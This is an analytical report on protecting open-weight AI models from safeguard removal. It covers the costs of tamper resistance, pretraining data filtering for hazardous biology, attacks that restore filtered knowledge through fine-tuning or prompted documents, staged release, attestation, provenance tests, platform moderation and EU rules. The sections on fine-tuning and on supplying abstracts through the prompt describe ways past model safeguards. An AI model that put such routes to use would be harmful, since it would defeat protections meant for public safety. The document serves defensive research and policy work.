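Nobody in this field claims to have built a safeguard that can't be removed. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the most a defence can do is make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Researchers disagree about whether that is worth pursuing.

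Tamirisa and colleagues think tamper resistance is worthwhile. They assume that the attacker has limited computing power, because someone who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost could train a new model instead. They also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that tamper resistance would help them meet it. Qi and colleagues accept that these defences may make tampering harder for some attackers, but warn that exaggerated claims about them can mislead developers and policymakers. A developer who wrongly believes a safeguard is durable may release a model that they would otherwise have withheld.

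Tampering currently costs very little. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risk, estimates that it costs about $200 to overcome the most durable safeguard so far, leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Both are rough estimates for small models, and they include computing power but not expertise or data. The essay argues that expertise is also becoming less of a barrier, because AI agents can increasingly do the engineering.

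The essay then asks how expensive removal would have to be today to stay out of an attacker's reach for several years:

required cost today = B · r^T

B is the attacker's budget, T is the number of years, and r is the factor by which computing costs fall each year. Better hardware alone gives r = 1.4. Including more efficient training methods gives r = 4.2, though the essay treats that figure as uncertain. Over three years, costs would fall by a factor of 2.7 at the lower rate or 74 at the higher one.

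The second figure is probably too pessimistic about the removal of safeguards. More efficient training methods make it cheaper to train a replacement model, but they don't necessarily make it cheaper to remove the safeguards from an existing one. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, cost an estimated $10 million. At r = 4.2, an equivalent would cost about $7,700 after five years, and an attacker would have no reason to pay more than that to remove the original's safeguards.

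The cost that matters also depends on the attacker. Tse and colleagues describe four types of attacker, from ordinary users to groups with resources like a developer's. The budgets in the table are illustrative, and the last two columns show the results of the essay's formula over three years.

| Attacker | Assumed budget | Cost needed today, r = 1.4 | Cost needed today, r = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
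| Ordinary user, who doesn't modify weights | – | – | – |
| Skilled developer with a single machine | $1,000 | $2,700 | $74,000 |
| Professional team | $100,000 | $274,000 | $7.4 million |
| Group with resources like a developer's | $10 million | $27 million | $741 million |

A defence that costs $200 to remove would not deter any of the last three. One that costs 20 times as much to remove would deter the skilled developer for three years if hardware were the only thing that improved. Making removal too expensive for the best-funded groups is unrealistic, because they could train their own model for less than the sums in the bottom row.

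The table lists no cost for ordinary users because they can wait for someone else to remove the safeguard. Tse and colleagues point out that a single professional team can publish an altered model for everyone to download. If removal costs $10,000 and 10,000 people download the result, that is $1 per person. To prevent most misuse, removal must therefore cost more than the most capable person willing to publish can spend, which is much harder to achieve than exceeding a typical attacker's budget.

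According to the essay, someone who can pay for the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon may not mind spending another $10,000. A petty fraudster who expects to make a few hundred dollars might well give up at that price, but only if no other model would do. Anyone who wants what Llama-3-8B-Instruct can do has no reason to attack the TAR version, since the undefended version is also public and works better.

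Larger models might be more expensive to strip. The essay describes the possible relationship as

C = C₀ · (N / N₀)^k

where C is the cost of removal for a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and k describes how fast the cost grows with size. If removal costs $200 at 7 billion parameters, keeping a $10,000 attacker out for three years at r = 1.4 would require a k of about 2.1 for a model of 70 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 for one of 700 billion. If the number of steps stayed the same and each step cost more in proportion to the model's size, k would be 1. It could be lower, because larger models learn from fewer examples. The essay's author knew of no published measurement of k for any safeguard, so nobody can yet say whether the largest open-weight models would be meaningfully harder to strip.

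The case for tamper resistance is stronger when nobody is trying to defeat it. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service won't search for a way out of the flat region, so even local protection could preserve some of the model's refusals. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, CRL lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 without reducing the model's MMLU-Pro score. A fine-tuning service could also use such a defence against deliberate attacks, since the provider controls how customers train and for how long. Those benefits could justify a defence even if it delayed a determined attacker by only a few hours, provided that it had very little downside for honest users. TAR in its present form does not meet that condition.

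## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training, and most attempts to make it tamper-resistant, leave hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, so an attacker only has to get the model to use it. Pretraining data filtering aims to keep that knowledge out of the model by removing hazardous documents before training starts. If this works, an attacker has to train the model on the subject, which takes suitable texts and usually far more training than the ten or so examples that can undo refusals.

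*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on filtered data with models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text. When both kinds were fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology. The filtered models did not gain that knowledge, because the articles didn't contain it.

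### From keyword list to classifier

Training datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a developer can't afford to have a large language model read them all. O'Brien and colleagues used a cheap test to clear most documents and a more careful one for the rest:

1. A large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had identified as related to biological threats. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178.
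2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier read the remaining 8% and estimated the probability that each was hazardous. The researchers set a very cautious threshold, removing a document if any part of it scored above about 1%.
4. In the last stage of training, they replaced the removed documents with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier, so that the model would still read about as much science.

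The whole process, including building the list and training the classifier, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with 3.14 × 10²² for training the model:

filtering cost = (2.62 × 10²⁰) / (3.14 × 10²²) ≈ 0.8% of training compute

The percentage would be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because training would take more compute but filtering wouldn't.

A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and delete every document with two or more listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues also tried this, and it removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the last stage. Using the classifier would have lowered the last-stage figure to 5.0%.

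### Missed documents and wasted ones

Every filter lets some hazardous documents through and deletes some harmless ones. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous, and a keyword list flags 98% of the hazardous documents and 8% of the harmless ones. The developer can delete everything flagged, or only the documents that a classifier then confirms as hazardous. At a cautious setting, the classifier confirms 95% of the flagged hazardous documents and 50% of the flagged harmless ones. At a lenient setting, it confirms 80% and 10%. These invented rates give the following results.

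| Filter | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Share of corpus removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 200 | 799,200 | 8.1% |
| List and cautious classifier | 690 | 399,600 | 4.1% |
| List and lenient classifier | 2,160 | 79,920 | 0.9% |

Compared with the list alone, the lenient classifier keeps about 719,000 more harmless documents and 1,960 more hazardous ones, or one hazardous document for every 367 harmless ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on which harmless documents the list deletes. Most would be about biology and medicine. If the corpus had a million harmless documents on those subjects and the list deleted 700,000 of them, the model would lose 70% of its harmless training data in those fields, even though the list deleted only 8% of the corpus.

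In O'Brien and colleagues' own test, the keyword list caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. About 36% of the documents in that test set were hazardous. Such documents are much rarer on the web, so most of what the list removes from real training data is probably harmless.

The damage done by the missed documents is harder to estimate. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that judges whole documents has to delete a lot of harmless text to catch such fragments. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens. Each flagged token either stays in the text without the model being trained to predict it, or is replaced with a placeholder. They tested this by removing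 medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a few documents that the filter misses may affect them more. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models will need stricter filtering. Rathi and Radford's results are somewhat encouraging, since even a poor classifier worked well when they set it to remove more text and trained the model for long enough.

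### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark.

Many of the original questions were easy to guess. Someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a second test that checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the four options together. The table shows the scores in per cent.

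| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, with classifier in last stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

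When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may come from skill at ruling out bad answers rather than knowledge of biology.

Filtering had little effect on general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one reading comprehension test, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model. The general tests contain few questions on advanced biology, where losing harmless papers would matter most.

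Even the unfiltered model didn't know much hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it could answer about half of the original WMDP questions, and they say their models are weaker than other open-weight models of similar size. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a model from acquiring modest expertise, but not that it would work on a model with expert-level ability.

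### How much retraining they withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Earlier defences, including the unlearning methods and TAR, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

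The longest attack the researchers tried was 10,000 steps, so that figure is not a measured breaking point. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result less favourably, as the amount of training needed to restore the lost performance. They estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time. The essay on tamper resistance gave a rough figure of $200, which is also small.

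O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier and argue that data may be a stronger one. The WMDP datasets and tests, a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to make, and the dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. But that figure includes the test questions, so it overstates the cost of the training text. The barrier also varies by subject. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the data needed to retrain a protein model is already public.

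Missing knowledge also doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of resistance to retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment with two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, one filtered and one unfiltered. The experimenters rescaled some of each model's weights without changing its behaviour, then gave the original and rescaled versions the same short fine-tuning on hazardous biology. Afterwards, the rescaled filtered model was 8.7 percentage points more accurate than the original filtered model, while the rescaled unfiltered model was 17.3 points less accurate than the original unfiltered one. The fine-tuning used plain gradient descent, which is sensitive to the scale of the weights, so the differences might be smaller with other training methods. Still, a developer can't tell how well a model will resist retraining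 just by testing what it knows at release.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by adding false documents about biological threats to the training data. This made the models slightly slower to learn during an attack, but it often raised their scores on the hazardous biology tests before any attack. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

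### Supplying the missing knowledge

Someone can supply the missing knowledge without retraining the model, by putting the right document in the prompt or giving the model a search tool to find it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how the model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. The two defences therefore have different weaknesses.

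| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Resists for much longer | Fails early | Resists for much longer |
| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Resists partly | Resists | Resists |
| Relevant abstract in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, with the abstract in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row is the one that matters most for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can combine the two attacks.

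O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool may add little danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. That is reasonable when the answer is a fact on a single page, but less convincing when the user wouldn't know what to search for or couldn't understand the results. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement in their maliciously trained gpt-oss to removing its refusals and letting it use a web browser. A capable model can evidently benefit a good deal from searching, and future models will probably benefit more.

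The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could train a model without hazardous biology in its training data, then connect the model to a specialist database only for verified customers, such as vaccine researchers.

### Why filtering seemed to fail for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction in biology data. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but the two models performed about equally well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not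 lead to easy wins", and Casper and colleagues cite the result as an example of ineffective filtering.

The result is good evidence that halving a subject's share of the training data isn't enough. If a fact appears in 100 documents, a model trained on 50 of them will probably still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, and the gpt-oss comparison is much weaker evidence about that approach. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores.

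Wallace and colleagues suggest a more hopeful reading, that attackers may gain little by giving gpt-oss the biology text missing from its training data. But if the model did as well without that text, it had probably learned the subject anyway, which would not reassure a developer trying to prevent that.

It is hard to learn more about filtering from other companies' models. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power they spent on filtering, so outsiders can't tell whether a poor result reflects the method or how a company applied it.

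### Toxicity, refusals and hacking

Filtering changes what a model knows much more than how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the Maini models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

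One explanation is that a model has to recognise harmful text in order to avoid producing it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, but not to technical knowledge. A model can put an insult together from words it learned elsewhere, without knowing any particular fact. The steps of a laboratory technique are precise, and only a small share of documents describe them, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge.

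Rathi and Radford found that a model without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, though they had expected that it might be harder to train to do this. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has also done poorly on some niche scientific topics.

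Cybersecurity is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Administrators use reports of software flaws to fix them, but intruders can use the same reports to break in. Defenders also need to know how an attack works to test whether a fix stops it. If a developer removed these reports from the training data, the model would become less useful to both sides, and defenders might lose more if attackers could switch to another model.

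Separating documents about hacking from the rest would also be difficult. The keyword list for biology works because hazardous papers use technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere, but security terms appear throughout programming manuals, discussion forums and comments in ordinary code. Even a perfect filter for texts about hacking would leave the model able to program, read error messages and try another approach when one fails. Gpt-oss's failures on hacking challenges came mostly from weaknesses in those general skills, which suggests that improving them would make a model better at hacking even if it had never read about the subject. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skill as an unsolved problem for filtering.

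### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford trained text models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that the effect of filtering grew with size. They express it as a slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

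The second figure deserves some caution because a 7,000-fold slowdown seems to lie outside the range the researchers measured. For models trained in this way, compute grows roughly with the square of size, so the smallest model would have used about 870 times less compute than the largest. But the largest filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams, which supports the general finding.

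Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, they compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins with laboratory results. Filtering lowered the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, while predictions for other proteins hardly changed. They also cite work by Roland and colleagues that found a growing effect in text models of up to 5 billion parameters.

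Filtering that has a larger initial effect isn't necessarily harder to undo. The cost of restoring the lost capability rose with the size of the protein model, but retraining the largest one on the missing proteins took less than $80 of computing time.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reached a less encouraging result for filtering alone. They removed medical documents from the training data of text models and counted how many tokens of medical articles it took to make each model predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested a method that actively suppresses medical knowledge during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the direction that makes medical text harder to predict:

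θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_med(θ)

θ stands for the weights, L_med is the model's error on medical text, η is the usual step size, and c sets the strength of the suppression. This step adds the gradient to increase the error, where ordinary training would subtract it. In practice, the researchers passed the gradient through a standard optimiser. The table gives the tokens needed for recovery, in millions.

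| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression became harder to undo as the models grew, but document filtering did not. At the largest size, suppression took about 20 times as many tokens to overcome as filtering alone, though even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. Suppression also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, but less than token filtering did at the largest size.

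The two studies measured different things, so these figures don't necessarily contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood training on up to 305 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles. A model may improve at this by learning the articles' vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about their contents. An attacker can therefore satisfy this measure more easily. The reported durability of filtering depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

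### Filtering at AI companies

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers already do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that companies mentioning it had not said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. "Filtering" can also mean different things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists data filtering among its safety measures, but the filters it describes remove duplicates, personal data and sexual content. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs. Filtering of that kind gives no reason to expect the model to be ignorant of biological weapons.

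The evidence for filtering as a safeguard is strongest for biology and medicine, in text models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Those models are small by current standards, and the result for the much larger gpt-oss was disappointing, though OpenAI used a weaker method. Where filtering has worked, it protects against people who can remove a model's refusals but have neither the data nor the skill to teach it a new subject. It also survives harmless fine-tuning, which often removes other safeguards by accident. It offers little protection against someone with the right papers and about $100 for computing, or against anyone who downloads the retrained model that person publishes.

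## Controls on release, hosting and modification

Data filtering and tamper-resistant training build protection into the weights, and both fail once someone publishes a copy without that protection. Other controls govern who receives the weights, which copies are easy to find and what the law requires of people who modify a model. The table compares the technical ones.

| Control | What it prevents | What it only detects | Maturity |
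|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights private | Direct changes to the weights, unless someone steals them | Misuse through the API | Routine for closed models |
| Hosting weights for customers | Customers copying the weights | Misuse that shows in the host's records | Routine at large cloud companies |
| Staged release | Public misuse of the weights before the last stage | Dangerous abilities that early testers find | In use, but voluntary |
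| Hardware that attests which model is running | Nothing by itself | Any change to the model on a server | Established for ordinary software, new for large AI models |
| Encrypted weights with keys held in hardware | Running or changing the model without permission | Nothing by itself | Not yet demonstrated on the largest models |
| Provenance tests | Nothing by itself | Which model a copy descends from | Research methods that a skilled modifier can defeat |

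### Keeping the weights on a server

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish private weights at any time but can't withdraw them once they are published. Customers can still distil a closed model or fine-tune it covertly, but the provider can search its records and close their accounts.

A developer can have another company host its model, as Anthropic does with AWS. This protects the weights only if the developer hasn't also published them.

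Hosting also concentrates valuable weights and data in a few places. Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open models for customers, disclosed in the autumn of 2026 that intruders had viewed some customers' datasets and the weights of their unfinished models. According to Clubic's *Hugging Face*, a French news article from that November, the security firm Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that had reported intrusions in October. Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads an open model can, including publishing the weights.

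### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer opens access gradually and observes the results of each stage before starting the next. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because the model's abilities could serve both attackers and defenders. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, present this release as an example for others to follow.

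The staged release didn't limit what people did with GLM-5.3 afterwards. By September, a company was renting out altered versions through a web browser. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Anthropic reported that month that the model could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic also reported that, in a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request once researchers had removed its restrictions. Staging gives defenders a head start, which is most useful when they can fix the problem before the weights come out, as security teams can with a browser flaw. A few weeks' warning helps much less against fraud or a biological weapon.

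A developer can also stop before the last stage and let only approved people download the weights. This is riskier than giving the same people access to a hosted copy, because any of them could leak the weights. If 100 recipients each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones to decide how openly to release them. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model, whose risks would remain acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. The developer should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a developer puts a model in the wrong zone and publishes it, only measures outside the model, such as better defences against cyberattacks, can reduce the harm. Researchers are also trying to train selected capabilities into separate modules that a developer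 could leave out of the public release, but they have demonstrated this only on a small scale.

These choices are mostly voluntary. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

### Hardware that checks which model is running

A chip can attest, or certify, which model a server has loaded. In outline, this takes three steps:

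1. The chip computes a hash, a short string of digits derived from the weights and the software that runs them.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. Whoever wants to check the server verifies the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved ones.

In symbols, the chip returns

report = Sign_k( H(weights, software), n )

where H is the hash function, k is the secret key and n is a random number that the checker has just sent, so that the server can't reuse an old report. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash.

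A customer or regulator could use attestation to confirm that a host is running exactly the model that an evaluator tested. But a mismatch doesn't show how the model has changed. A harmless customer-service version and a version without refusals would both fail the check, so somebody would have to approve and list every legitimate variant. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines have no reason to send anyone an attestation report.

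Attestation could prevent misuse if the developer also encrypted the weights and supplied the decryption key only to approved hardware. A hospital, for example, could then run a model on its own premises without being able to read or change the weights. Tse and colleagues consider such methods promising in principle, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model. As with other restricted releases, a single customer who extracted the decrypted weights could publish them.

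### Tracing modified copies

Provenance tests identify which known model a modified copy came from. This is often possible because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. A simple test could compare two models' weights, written as long lists a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / ( ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ )

Suppose the original list has a length of 100, and fine-tuning adds a change of length 2 at right angles to it. The similarity between the original and the copy is then 100 / √(100² + 2²), or about 0.9998. Two models trained separately from scratch would typically have a similarity close to 0.

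A developer can also make a model easier to trace by watermarking its weights, which means hiding a pattern in them that should survive later changes. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that the methods still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators after an incident. Watermarks in a model's outputs can help trace AI-generated text and images, though anyone who holds the weights can remove the watermarking mechanism.

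A provenance match shows only where a model came from, so a host would need a separate test of whether the copy still refuses harmful requests. Hosts would also have to deal with false matches. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* reports that Hugging Face has more than three million models. If a provenance test wrongly matched 0.1% of them to a particular original, each search would produce about 3,000 false matches.

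The most practical use of knowing a model's ancestry may be to keep licence conditions attached to modified copies. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that an original model's restrictions are often missing from modified versions that people upload. A host that knew which model a copy came from could display the original terms on the copy's page and tell the uploader which conditions still apply.

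### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause on code, which covers content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". A model without refusals doesn't automatically count as designed for these purposes under the policy, and the company has said that models without refusals aren't necessarily harmful.

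In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Qazinform, citing a security publication, reported that the model was removed for breaching the content policy. But Stokel-Walker found that several other models marketed for offensive security were still available in November. One model's creators claimed they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond when he asked why it had removed one such model and left the others.

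The same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, whose name lacked the reference to offensive use. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. If Hugging Face judges a model's purpose mainly by the uploader's description, uploaders can comply by changing the description without changing the weights.

Removing a model from a popular site can be worthwhile even when determined criminals could make their own, because most people who could misuse a model will take the version that is easiest to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals stripping safeguards themselves is different from a platform distributing the results to everyone.

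Hugging Face has unevenly enforced even its clearer rule against sexual content made without the explicit consent of the person shown. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the company had removed some nudification tools after earlier investigations but still hosted many others.

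When one host bans models, users can move them to another. In 2025, a model-sharing site banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media, users organised to save the models and reuploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face could let only verified members publish models, or set more requirements for people who download them. Most of its models are currently available without an account. Clubic reports that Irene Solaiman, the company's head of public policy, worries that repeated attacks on open platforms will force those platforms to restrict access, which would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to participate. A narrower rule would burden them less. The platform could use provenance tests to find copies of the most capable models, test whether they still refuse dangerous requests, and require identity checks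 only for copies that don't.

### Who should have the legal duty

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications.

Governments could regulate modifiers directly, so that a regulator could act against the person who removed a safeguard without relying on the original developer. Even if modifiers only had to register, the regulator would know who is changing which models. But there are thousands of modifiers, and many are small companies that would find compliance expensive. Their numbers can also grow quickly. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, went from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Some modifiers may not know that they have weakened a model's refusals, or may lack the access they would need to repair them.

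Another approach is to make upstream developers responsible for limiting the risks of modification. The law could require them to verify customers, monitor fine-tuning, restrict certain changes and leave a safety margin when they judge how dangerous a model could become. This would affect fewer and richer companies, many of which already do some of these things. But it would also encourage them to collect more data on their customers and to forbid useful modifications as a precaution. A company could also try to evade the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. The biggest gap is in open-weight models, for which many of these measures are impractical.

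Under the third approach, governments would publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, applies to modifiers, but they would pass no new regulation on modification. Tort law can cover harms that no regulator foresaw, and it costs modifiers nothing if they cause no harm. However, a victim would have to prove that a developer or modifier was careless and that this caused the injury. That is difficult when the defendant holds most of the evidence, and nearly impossible when the modifier is anonymous.

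Williams and colleagues recommend combining the approaches. They say governments should at least issue voluntary guidance, and that any regulation of upstream developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. They also want regulators to investigate whether modified models were involved in real harms, and to be ready to regulate some modifiers if the other measures are not enough.

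They propose that such duties apply only when the original model is already regulated and the modifier meets one of two conditions:

- The modifier significantly altered its safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly.
- The modifier has another reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk, for example because the upstream developer had warned against it.

Anyone who modified a model and met either condition would have to register, then show that the change didn't raise the risk too much or that other measures had reduced it. A school that unknowingly weakened a model's refusals would normally be exempt, but someone who deliberately removed the same model's refusals and published it would have to comply, even if the change took very little computing power.

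The proposal has two weaknesses. Williams and colleagues want evidence of harm before governments impose these duties, but they acknowledge that such evidence is scarce because it is hard to trace a harm to a modification. People who publish stripped models under false names are also unlikely to register. Hosting platforms are easier to find than these people, so a law could require platforms to ask for proof of registration before they distribute a model advertised as having no safeguards. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosts to further research.

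### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft.

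In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Modifiers often can't know or estimate the original's training compute. In that case, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

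The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each parameter, the computer does about two operations to process a token and four to work out how the weights should change. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens therefore takes

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

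and the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is higher by a factor of

(10²⁵ / 3) / (4.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 8 million

Even the lower fallback threshold is about 79,000 times the compute used in this training run. To exceed the upper one, the modifier would have to train the model on about 7.9 trillion tokens. A million tokens is also a high estimate for an attack, since in several experiments a hundred examples or fewer were enough to undo refusals. Editing the weights without further training uses even less compute.

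When the modifier does know the original figure, retraining all the weights makes them a provider only if they use more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out.

The threshold is also far too high to cover most attempts to teach a model something dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their filtered models used 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. The models were originally trained on about 550 billion tokens, so the attack used roughly 600 times less compute than the one-third threshold.

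The one-third rule is a reasonable way to identify companies that have put enough work into a model to have effectively made a new one, and it spares small businesses a lot of paperwork. But compute is a poor measure of the danger of removing safeguards. Under the guidelines, a person who removes a powerful model's refusals and publishes it will almost never become a provider. Even a modifier who passes the threshold generally has to document only the changes and the new training data. The exception is a modifier of a model with systemic risk, who would also take on the additional duties for such models, according to Slaughter and May's summary.

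A court could read the Act differently, because the guidelines aren't legally binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Slaughter and May, the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the compute threshold only indicates this. A regulator might therefore argue that removing the safeguards from a highly capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. For now, the Commission's interpretation makes such a case unlikely, although the Commission expects more modifiers to become providers in future.

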